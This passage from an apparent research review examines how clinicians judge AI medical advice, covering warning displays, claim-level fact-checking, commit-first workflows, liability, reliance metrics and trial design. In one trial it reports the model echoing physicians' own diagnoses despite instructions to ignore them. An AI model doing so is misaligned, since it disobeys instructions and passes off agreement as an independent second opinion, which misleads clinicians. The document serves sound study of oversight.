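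Half of the AI's recommendations were flawed, far more than a hospital would tolerate, which makes a red light look more informative than it would be in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In 100 cases with a 50% error rate, it would be red for 40 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones, so 89% of the red lights would be justified. If the AI were wrong in only 10 of the 100 cases, the light would be red for 8 wrong recommendations and 9 right ones. More than half of the red lights would then be false alarms, and a busy clinician might start to ignore them. Two wrong recommendations would also get a green light, which could make the clinician less likely to check them than if there were no light.

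The sample size also needs explaining, because 72 people took part but DecenTrialz's listing of the trial still gave a target of 50 in March 2026. There are innocent reasons to recruit more people, but if the researchers did so after looking at early results, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the confidence interval.

### Claims that clinicians can check one by one

*Atomic fact-checking* is meant to show the clinician which part of a recommendation is wrong, which a red light does not do. Software splits the recommendation into claims small enough to be true or false on their own, and links each one to a guideline passage. For the man with suspected pheochromocytoma, one claim might be that the first test should measure metanephrines, and another that he needs an alpha-blocker before a beta-blocker. The clinician could then read the passage linked to the claim she doubts.

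Adams, Marx and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether this display increases trust in AI treatment recommendations. The 356 clinicians each gave 21 trust ratings. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of making AI transparent.

The outcome measured was trust, and the reported results do not include how often clinicians made correct decisions. The increase could be a large improvement if clinicians mainly gained trust in correct recommendations, or no improvement if they gained trust in correct and incorrect ones alike.

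In another experiment, clinicians did judge correctness. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that looks up documents before answering and shows a preview of the source text beside each reference. Thirty urologists assessed both on ten cases. They rated 73% of UroBot's recommendations correct, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's, and found 84% of UroBot's sources verifiable, compared with 35% of ChatGPT's. They also trusted UroBot more, which seems sensible if its answers really were better. But the two systems differed in more than their display, so the experiment does not show how much the source previews contributed to that trust.

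Software can check the claims as well as link them to sources, which saves the clinician work, but the check itself can be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 of the 14,274 claims about European heart guidelines that an automated checker had accepted. Five were wrong, and the researchers estimated an error rate of 3.2% among all the accepted claims (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

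None of the five claims was fabricated. Two gave the threshold for a fast atrial rhythm as 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. One presented a Class IIa recommendation, which doctors should consider, as Class I, which they should follow. A clinician could catch either error by opening the guideline, but she has little reason to do so when the claim has already passed a check.

Disagreement between checkers can show a clinician where to look. Experts found errors in 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second model disputed, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen accepted claims. These percentages match 3 of 11 claims and 2 of 89, so the first is very uncertain.

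The researchers suggest that using several checkers could catch most of the remaining errors, because the second model refuted three of the five wrong claims and called another unverifiable. That is probably too optimistic, since their sample contained an unusually large share of disputed claims. Their overall estimate implies that disputed claims made up only about 4% of all accepted claims and contained about a third of the errors. A clinician who reviewed only the disputed claims would use her time very efficiently but miss roughly two-thirds of the errors.

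A more basic weakness of claim-by-claim checking is that it can only check claims the AI has made. If the AI recommends a beta-blocker and never mentions the alpha-blocker, every claim on the screen may match a guideline even though the plan is dangerous. To catch the omission, the software would have to start from the guideline, list what the plan should contain, and look for each item.

### How the AI did with similar patients

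Another kind of display shows clinicians how the AI has performed on cases similar to the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but seeing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

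This makes sense because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it can't help a clinician decide when to be more careful. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of all cases, but in only 11 of 20 past cases of middle-aged men with attacks of headache and sweating. The second figure would give the clinician a reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis of a similar patient. The result also suggests that the case-by-case rating in the traffic-light trial had more effect than the benchmark figure, although the two studies differ too much to be sure.

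General information about a model's quality can falsely reassure clinicians. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians a model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed.

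A display of results on similar cases could also show the recovery counts that the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study failed to tally themselves. If the screen had shown that 19 of 27 treated patients with one label recovered, and 12 of 17 with the other, or about 70% in each group, the labels would have been much harder to believe.

However, the software needs enough similar cases with confirmed diagnoses. If it got 11 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Including a wider range of patients would make the estimate more precise but less relevant to this patient. The software also has to find similar cases using the medical record, so it could not match the man with other people taking decongestants if nobody has written down that he takes one.

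Gurney and colleagues observe that participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the system, and suggest that calibration comes from exposure rather than explanation. A simpler reading is that participants just followed a useful signal in each case, without learning when to trust the AI. If exposure had taught them that, they should have continued to do well after the signal disappeared. It is also unclear whether the benefit extends to doctors, because the study's account does not describe the 272 participants as clinicians.

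### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The remedies so far add something to the screen. A hospital could instead change the order of work, so that the clinician commits to a diagnosis before she sees the AI's. She can then test the AI's reasons against her own opinion, and any disagreement is a cue to look again.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the human-first group answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers and the case into the system, and then revised or kept their answers.

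In both groups, the model could combine the two opinions in a table that listed each diagnosis, whether the physician or the AI had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. This is similar to the two-sided explanation that seemed promising with lay readers.

Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% in the human-first group and 85% in the AI-first group. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).

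This is evidence that an early suggestion can help more than a late one, which counts against advising clinicians to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's. One likely reason is that the AI was very good at these cases. It scored 87% on average alone, so physicians could gain simply by following it more often, as in the radiology experiment. A physician who has already written down a diagnosis must abandon it to benefit from a better one. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI is more persuasive when its suggestion comes first.

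That same persuasiveness would do harm when the AI is wrong. The researchers planted no errors and did not report separate scores for cases the AI got wrong, so the trial provides little evidence on whether committing to an answer first protects physicians from bad advice. The dermatology experiment suggests it might, since physicians there seemed to defer more to written reasons they saw before making their own diagnosis. The two findings are compatible if seeing the AI's answer early makes physicians follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong.

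The late suggestions may also have been worse. When the researchers compared the physicians' and the AI's answers in 58 cases, all three of the physician's first diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of human-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first ones. In human-first cases, the AI received the physician's answers before writing its own and seems to have repeated them, despite instructions to disregard them. Physicians in that group may therefore have received less of a second opinion than they thought, and could easily have mistaken this repetition for independent confirmation.

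Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case from the notes alone and hiding its result until the physician has committed, so that neither influences the other. The trial did not include this arrangement, which would be a fairer test of committing first.

The size of the human-first group's gain from AI is also uncertain. The 75% score without AI came from that group's own first answers, so the later 82% reflects both a second look at the case and the AI's help. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show how much of the gain came from the second look.

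A physician who commits to a judgment first must still decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with their own view, even when it would lead them to the right answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who committed first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after consulting the AI but made them worse in 12.

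A table of evidence for and against each diagnosis could help by directing the physician to the findings that the disagreement depends on. If she suspects panic disorder and the AI suggests pheochromocytoma, she will learn more from a metanephrine test than from rereading either argument. But the trial did not test the table separately. AI-first physicians could skip it, and the software failed to show it in 10% of human-first cases.

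### Time

All of these remedies take more of the clinician's time, or require the same time to be spent differently. In Everett and colleagues' trial, human-first physicians averaged 688 seconds per case and AI-first physicians 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Six human-first physicians had not always followed the procedure, for instance by pasting in a case without their own answers. Without them, the human-first average was 723 seconds, and the 92-second difference from the AI-first group was statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients.

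A doctor is unlikely to spend that half hour on every patient, and she may not need to. Software could require her to commit to a judgement only when a mistake would be dangerous, or when other models give a different answer from the AI's. Relying on disagreement takes none of her time when the models agree, but it misses the errors they share. Requiring her judgement for every decision of a certain type, such as sending home a patient with chest pain, would avoid that problem. In real emergencies, there may be no time for any of this, as the FDA acknowledges in its guidance.

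Checking is also easier with written cases than at work. The physicians in the trials from Pakistan and the United States had all the relevant findings on one page, no patient waiting and, in the American trial, a reminder that the AI could be wrong. Everett and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses, partly because doctors in practice have to collect the information themselves. The imaging study offers a warning from actual practice, since emergency physicians kept their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output.

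A trial in working clinics could randomly assign doctors either to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer or to see the answer immediately, then follow their patients until the correct diagnosis was clear. It should also record how often doctors type a token diagnosis just to reach the AI's answer. This shortcut would save time but remove the benefit of committing first, and it is much more tempting at the end of a long shift than in a paid one-hour session.

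### Liability

Legal risk may give doctors a reason to spend the extra time. In a study with mock jurors, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had read a scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the first reading is done without the AI, double reading is a form of committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's.

The mock jurors were judging how careful the radiologist had been, so their leniency is not evidence that reading twice prevents mistakes. Everett and colleagues' results even raise the possibility that a workflow that looks more careful to a jury leads to slightly worse decisions, at least when the AI is accurate. Since 53% is a majority, a radiologist who reads every scan twice would still face considerable legal risk.

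To benefit from a double reading in court, a radiologist would presumably have to prove that she did the first one, so she would need to save it before the AI's output appears. The saved reading could also count against her if she had correctly spotted a bleed, then dropped the finding because the AI reported a normal scan. Ignoring a red traffic-light warning would leave similar evidence. Hospitals that adopt these displays should expect some doctors to protect themselves by deferring to every warning, including false alarms.

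## How to measure calibration and error detection

A hospital that adds a warning light, or makes doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, needs to know whether doctors now catch more of the AI's errors or have only changed how often they follow it. The two most readily available measures, a trust questionnaire and the share of correct decisions, cannot be used to tell which has happened.

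### Why trust scores and overall accuracy fall short

Questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Even a perfect correlation would not show calibration, because a questionnaire usually gives one score for the whole system, not one for each answer.

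Overall accuracy measures real decisions, but it can rise by the same amount whether people learn to spot the AI's errors or just follow a mostly correct AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that analysed photographs and specifications. Explanations made their decisions more accurate by making them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, this raised their average accuracy.

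Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but neither measure separates good reliance from bad. The experiments also used other measures that make this distinction, but researchers have not settled on a common set. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested laypeople or crowd workers.

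### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a clinician works through them once without its reasons and once with them. (In a real study she would remember the cases, but an invented clinician can forget.)

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 68 | 76 |
| Right answers overridden | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answers followed | 8 | 12 |
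| Wrong answers overridden | 12 | 8 |

Most of the useful measures come from these four counts. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, here 80%. The two basic rates are:

*H* = right answers followed / all right answers

*F* = wrong answers followed / all wrong answers

Suppose a clinician reviews 100 AI answers, and a share *p* = 80% of them are correct. She follows a share *H* of the correct answers and a share *F* of the wrong ones, so *F* is her rate of over-reliance and 1 − *H* is her rate of under-reliance. When the AI gives reasons, *H* rises from 85% to 95% and *F* from 40% to 60%. The share of cases in which she correctly follows or overrides the AI is *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*), which rises from 80% to 84%. A study that reported only this share would show an improvement but not the four additional wrong answers she accepted.

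A related measure is the accuracy of her final diagnoses, calculated separately for AI-right and AI-wrong cases:

accuracy when the AI is wrong = correct final diagnoses in AI-wrong cases / all AI-wrong cases

The formula for AI-right cases has the same form. With only two possible diagnoses, accuracy in AI-wrong cases is 1 − *F*. With more than two, accuracy can be lower, because a clinician who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. That counts as a failure in split accuracy but a success in the override rate, so reporting both is best.

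Comparing clinicians' accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong can also exaggerate the harm from bad advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Automation bias may well explain part of that gap, but AI is often wrong on cases that are hard for people too, so some of these clinicians might have made the same mistakes without any advice. To measure the harm, researchers need to take the cases the AI gets wrong and compare clinicians' accuracy on them with and without its advice.

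### Using the person's first answer

Following a right answer is not always reliance, because the clinician may have reached the same diagnosis herself. If she records her own answer before she sees the AI's, researchers can look only at the disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two measures that Schemmer and co-workers introduced. In words, they are:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

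relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose each of the 100 cases has two possible diagnoses, and the clinician's first answer matched the AI's in 50 of the 80 cases it got right and 6 of the 20 it got wrong. She would have been right in 64 cases on her own. If she never drops an answer that the AI shares, the earlier counts give these results:

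| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 18 of 30 (60%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 14 (86%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

The reasons made her much better at accepting correction and much worse at standing her ground.

These measures are based on disagreement, so they leave out the six cases in which she and the AI made the same mistake and nobody caught it. They also leave out cases in which the two were wrong in different ways, as when a physician suspects ringworm and switches to the AI's equally wrong diagnosis of atopic dermatitis. Because they require the clinician to answer before seeing the AI's answer, they may not predict what happens when the AI's answer comes first.

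A study that measures only over-reliance cannot detect when people wrongly reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, four of them medical. When people's own answers conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its right answers only 34% of the time and kept their own right answers 80% of the time, a pattern quite different from most accounts of over-reliance. For four of the ten datasets, the researchers estimated these rates by comparing separate groups with and without AI.

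Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right and the clinician has a 50% chance, following it is the better decision even in the one case in ten where it fails. They define reliance as how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare her results with those of an ideal reader who makes the best possible use of both answers and the case details. They then split her shortfall into two parts:

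reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

*B* is the clinician's actual score and *R* is the ideal reader's. *R*ᵐ is the score of an ideal reader who must side with the AI as often as she does, and *R*₀ is the better of the AI's score and her own unaided score. Suppose *R* is 90 correct cases, *R*ᵐ is 88, and *R*₀ is 80, the AI's score alone. If she gets 84 right when she sees the AI's reasons, she loses 20% of the possible benefit by siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and 40% by choosing the wrong occasions. Researchers can use this method to see clearly which problem matters more, but they have to estimate the ideal reader's score, which is difficult with few cases.

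### Shifts of belief

Follow-or-override counts miss a clinician who moves from 51% to 99% confidence in the same diagnosis. A study that asks for probabilities can measure the movement. One common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The student first gave atorvastatin a 30% chance, then moved to 85% after the AI recommended it. If researchers treat the recommendation as 100%, its weight is 55/70, or 79%. This measure is undefined when the initial estimate is already 100% and unstable when it is close to 100%.

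Khanna and colleagues' implied accuracy avoids treating the advice as certain. Let *L* be the odds after the advice divided by the odds before it, and *m* the number of possible answers. Then:

implied accuracy = *L* / (*L* + *m* − 1)

For this student, *L* is about 13.2 and *m* is 5, which gives the same 77% as before. The formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely, so it gives a recommendation too much weight when the main alternative is another plausible drug.

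Both measures show how far advice moved a person, but not whether the person should have moved that far. Khanna and colleagues report that 83.7% of participants over-relied on the AI when it was right and 76.6% when it was wrong. They judged reliance against the AI's average accuracy, so a large move towards a right answer could count as over-reliance. That is odd, since the student may have recognised the answer on seeing it. Belief shifts are more informative when researchers compare shifts after right advice with shifts after wrong advice, and most informative when they also check how close the final probabilities came to the truth.

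### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers can ask a clinician how sure she is of each final decision and compare this with how often she is right. The simplest measure is overconfidence:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of decisions that are correct

It can be zero for someone whose confidence is badly wrong. Suppose she makes 50 decisions at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 35 right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%. But she was overconfident in the first group by ten points and underconfident in the second by ten. Calibration error picks this up by taking the gap within each confidence level, ignoring its sign, and averaging:

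calibration error = Σ (decisions at this level / all decisions) × |confidence − accuracy at this level|

The clinician's calibration error is ten points. A low error doesn't mean that a clinician's confidence shows which decisions to check. One who is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence has an error of zero, but she is equally confident in her right and wrong decisions. A correlation between confidence and correctness would show whether clinicians are more confident when they are right, but it would miss general overconfidence, so a study needs both measures.

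All these measures assess clinicians' own decisions and do not isolate their judgement of the AI. In the autism study, clinicians tended to be more confident when the AI was on, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was right. Asking them to rate their confidence in the AI's answer separately would help to show whether they had noticed its mistakes.

### False trust and the AI's accuracy

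False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, follows from *p*, *H* and *F*:

false trust = (1 − *p*)*F* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

In the worked example, an answer counts as judged correct if the clinician follows it. Of the answers she follows, 8 of 76 (10.5%) are wrong when the AI gives no reasons, and 12 of 88 (13.6%) are wrong when it does.

False trust leaves out the answers she overrides, so a reader who accepted one obviously right answer and rejected the other 99 would score zero. In the example, the reasons look more helpful when judged by her overrides. Half of her 24 overrides are mistakes when she doesn't see the reasons, compared with only 4 of 12 when she does.

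False trust also depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. The table keeps the clinician's behaviour fixed and changes only *p*.

| AI accuracy | False trust without reasons | False trust with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.0% | 38.7% |
| 80% | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| 95% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

A doctor who accepted every answer from the 95% accurate system would have a false trust of 5%, less than half the figure for the more careful reader of the 80% accurate one. This doesn't show that her judgement or her system's explanations were better. For the same reason, we can infer little about a more accurate medical AI from the rates of over 40% in the entrance-exam experiment. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because with a nearly perfect AI false trust is rare and every display seems to work.

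To compare displays across systems, researchers should report *H* and *F*, then calculate false trust for each display at the same AI accuracy. This still assumes that readers would behave the same way with a better or worse AI.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In the worked example, the clinician accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. She may have become better at telling them apart, or just more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

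*Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* applies the theory to referrals for possible cancer. The doctor forms an impression of how much each patient needs a referral. This impression is stronger on average for patients who need one, but the impressions of the two groups overlap. The doctor refers everyone whose impression exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. If she lowers it, she refers more of the patients with cancer and more of those without.

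Langer and co-workers proposed treating the checking of AI output in the same way, and Berger and colleagues build on their idea. The AI's right answers take the place of the patients who need referral, its wrong answers take the place of those who don't, and following an answer takes the place of referring. *H* is then the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. The two measures are:

*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

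*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is zero for someone with no leaning, negative for someone inclined to follow the AI and positive for someone inclined to override it.

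| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| z(*H*) | 1.04 | 1.64 |
| z(*F*) | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| *d'* | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| *c* | −0.39 | −0.95 |

The clinician's sensitivity (*d'*) hardly changes, but her criterion (*c*) falls a lot. If *d'* had stayed at 1.29 and only *c* had moved, she would have made about 83 correct choices instead of 80. Most of her improvement therefore came from following the AI's advice more often.

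That is not necessarily a fault. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, people can adjust their criterion to the payoffs of each outcome, and they should also adjust it to how often the AI is right. If wrongly following costs *k* times as much as wrongly overriding, the best criterion is:

best *c* = ln[*k*(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d'*

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the AI is right 80% of the time and *d'* is 1.29, the best *c* is about −1.07. The clinician was too sceptical without the AI's reasons, and seeing them brought her close to this value. If wrongly following the AI were four times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the best *c* would be zero, and the reasons would have moved her in the wrong direction.

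Berger and colleagues found a case of too much scepticism in a dataset where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have done much better by accepting more of its advice. The researchers also calculated *d'* and *c* for 16 conditions in which people saw explanations. They found no consistent change in either, which gives little support to the hope that explanations generally help people tell good advice from bad.

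A *d'* value is meaningful only if the researchers say what they counted as a signal and which cases they included. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports *d'* for detecting cancer with a computer's help, not for detecting the computer's errors. Berger and colleagues include only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI, while the table above includes all 100 cases.

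Computing *d'* over all cases or only over disagreements can change the conclusion. The clinician follows many right answers because she had already thought of them, so *d'* over all cases partly reflects what she knew before the AI answered. In the 44 disagreements of the worked example, her *d'* goes from 1.32 to 1.29, so the reasons did not help her choose between her answer and the AI's. If she had first agreed with 60 of the AI's right answers and 4 of its wrong ones, the same totals would give a *d'* of 0.42 without reasons and 0.84 with them, a clear improvement that barely shows in the figures for all cases.

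Small samples are another difficulty. With only 20 wrong answers, the margin of error on the change in *d'* from 1.29 to 1.39 would be nearly a whole unit either way. The formula also breaks down when someone follows all or none of the answers, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction in such cases:

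corrected rate = (number followed + 0.5) / (number of answers + 1)

The correction makes *d'* depend on the length of the test. A student who judged every answer correctly would get a *d'* of about 3.0 on a test with 11 right and 4 wrong answers, but about 4.9 on a test with 110 right and 40 wrong answers. Researchers should not compare corrected scores from tests of different lengths.

The theory also assumes that people's impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. A low *d'* doesn't show why people struggle to tell the two apart. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people can miss the signs of an error because of a poor interface, too little time or a lack of training, and each needs a different remedy.

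### When showing reasons does more good than harm

Whether to show reasons at all depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss and on how often each occurs. Let *g* be the rise in accuracy that reasons bring when the AI is right, and *l* the fall when it is wrong. A fraction *p* of cases gets the gain and the rest get the loss, so:

net effect = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Setting this to zero gives *pg* = *l* − *pl*, and so the break-even accuracy:

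*p\** = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Showing reasons produces more correct decisions than hiding them when the AI's accuracy is above *p\**. In the worked example, the gain is 10 points and the loss is 20, so *p\** is 67%. At the AI's actual accuracy of 80%, the net effect is 8 − 4 = 4 points, which matches the earlier rise from 80 to 84.

The medical students in the study by Khanna and colleagues gained 6.3 points and lost 4.9, so *p\** is about 44%. For the laypeople in the study by Xu, Hu and colleagues, prose added 4.8 points compared with the plain prediction when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong, so *p\** is about 58%. The AI was right in 83.3% of the laypeople's cases, which gives a net gain of 2.9 points and matches the difference in their overall results.

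These thresholds are much less certain than they look. Khanna and colleagues' adjusted estimate of the loss had a confidence interval of 0.3 to 8.6 points. Even if the gain were exactly 6.3 points, *p\** could lie between about 5% and 58%. The two studies also used different units. One measured the probability that students assigned to the right medicine, and the other measured the share of classifications that were correct.

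The formula so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives an example from pill checking: a false alarm is a minor disruption, but a missed error can put the wrong drug in a patient's hands. If an average mistake in AI-wrong cases costs *k* times as much as one in AI-right cases, the break-even accuracy becomes:

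*p\** = *kl* / (*g* + *kl*)

| *k* | Medical students | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | 61% | 73% |
| 5 | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 89% | 93% |

Reasons would do more harm than good if *k* were above about 3.5 for the students and 3.7 for the laypeople, given the AI's accuracy in each experiment.

A missed melanoma may do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, but that does not make *k* equal to 20, because the AI's reasons can also prevent missed cancers when the AI is right, and those gains deserve the same extra weight. If cancers were equally common among the AI's right and wrong answers, and reasons affected cancers and harmless moles equally, *k* would be 1 and *p\** would not change.

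Suppose cancers make up 10% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer does 20, the average mistake does 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 units of harm in the AI-right cases and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 in the AI-wrong ones. That makes *k* about 3.6 and raises *p\** for the laypeople from 58% to 83%, which is almost the same as their AI's accuracy. Prose that gave them more correct answers would then have almost no benefit. A hospital therefore needs to know which cases the AI gets wrong as well as how many.

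All these thresholds assume that *g* and *l* stay the same however often the AI is wrong. Nobody in these experiments used an AI that was right only 44% of the time, and people who did would probably soon stop believing its reasons. An AI that is nearly always right could also change both effects.

If mistakes are equally harmful whether the AI is right or wrong, the formula implies that reasons help as long as *l*/*g*, the ratio of loss to gain, is smaller than *p*/(1 − *p*). For an AI that is right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), the loss would have to be more than 19 times the gain before reasons did net harm. If mistakes were ten times as harmful when the AI is wrong, a loss of about twice the gain would be enough, and the worked example already reaches that ratio.

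## How to design a study that isolates the effect of visible reasoning

A hospital can use the break-even formula only if the AI's reasons caused the gain and the loss in it. To establish that, researchers must compare groups that differ only in the reasons they see. In many published trials, the groups also saw different AI answers.

### Five comparisons

| Comparison | What differs between the groups | What the result measures |
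|---|---|---|
| AI against no AI | The answer, the reasons and the time spent on both | Whether the product as a whole helps |
| Wrong against error-free advice | The answer and the reasons that come with it | How much harm wrong advice does |
| The same advice with and without reasons | Whether reasons appear | What the reasons add to the answer |
| Sound against flawed reasons for the same answer | The quality of the reasons | Whether readers respond to that quality |
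| Reasons against an equally long empty text | The information in the text | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of an argument |

Comparing AI with no AI cannot isolate the effect of visible reasoning, because the AI's answer alone could produce the whole effect. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of this kind by Goh and co-workers, who gave 50 physicians either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or those resources alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports another with 1,298 UK adults. The 12.2-point gain that Spitzer and colleagues found among radiologists has the same limitation, since they measured it against a group without AI.

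In their trial, Qazi and colleagues gave one group of physicians error-free advice and the other advice with planted errors. In their mammogram study, Dratsch and colleagues compared how the same readers responded to right and wrong suggestions. Neither study isolates the effect of visible reasoning, because changing the answer also requires changing any argument for it.

A study isolates the effect of visible reasoning only if the AI's answer stays the same across conditions. Khanna and colleagues showed medical students the same recommendations with and without explanations, and Xu, Hu and colleagues presented the same skin diagnosis in four displays. Adding a group without AI lets researchers separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) and *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can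 Be Misleading* (2020) both used all three groups (no AI, answer alone, and answer with explanation).

Park and colleagues used arguments with planted errors, Sun and colleagues used rationales about Miami, and He and colleagues shuffled the reasons for an insulin dose. Each study compared sound reasons with flawed ones for the same answer. If readers respond identically to both, they are not using the reasons to judge the answer, even if showing reasons improves their average accuracy.

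The least common comparison is with uninformative text. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces the idea to Langer and co-workers, who found that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences and proposed that people examine an explanation's content only when something prompts them to. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged how large a prediction model's error was. Some also read a text about that prediction, and others read one about a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong one, and the differences were not significant. Both texts raised confidence, although the increase with the wrong text narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051).

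A clinician would notice immediately if the text described somebody else's patient, so a medical trial needs text that fits the case but gives no reason to believe the answer. For the man with suspected pheochromocytoma, the versions might look like this:

| Version | Text after "Pheochromocytoma: measure metanephrines" |
|---|---|
| Answer only | None |
| Sound reasons | His headaches, sweating and racing heart come together in attacks, and his blood pressure is 178/104. |
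| Flawed reasons | His headaches, sweating and racing heart come together in attacks, and his sister had the same tumour. |
| Empty text | The system compared his history and measurements with the possible diagnoses, and this one fitted them best. |

### Keeping the answer the same

Researchers can keep the answer constant by generating the advice and its reasons once, then removing or replacing the reasons to make the other versions. Spitzer and colleagues prompted GPT-4 separately for each format, which they defend as a strength because it resembles real use. That design can help a hospital choose a prompt, but it cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning because the answer may also change between formats.

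Matching the AI's average accuracy between conditions is a weaker safeguard. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, each participant judged 50 randomly chosen cases, and the AI's average accuracy was almost the same with and without explanations (P = 0.90). Relying on averages works when each person judges many cases, but in a trial with 20 cases, one more correct answer raises the AI's accuracy by five percentage points.

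Researchers cannot hold the answer constant when participants converse freely with a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, participants could question the model as often as they liked, so each read different advice. This design is closer to how people use chatbots, but a study of the reasoning itself needs to show participants fixed text.

### The AI's errors

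Researchers have to decide how often the AI will be wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) recommends an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that participants have no general reason to favour its judgement or their own. This makes over-reliance easier to interpret. But clinicians now often work with a model that outscores them, at least on written cases. A study with an evenly matched AI cannot show how far they would defer to a better one.

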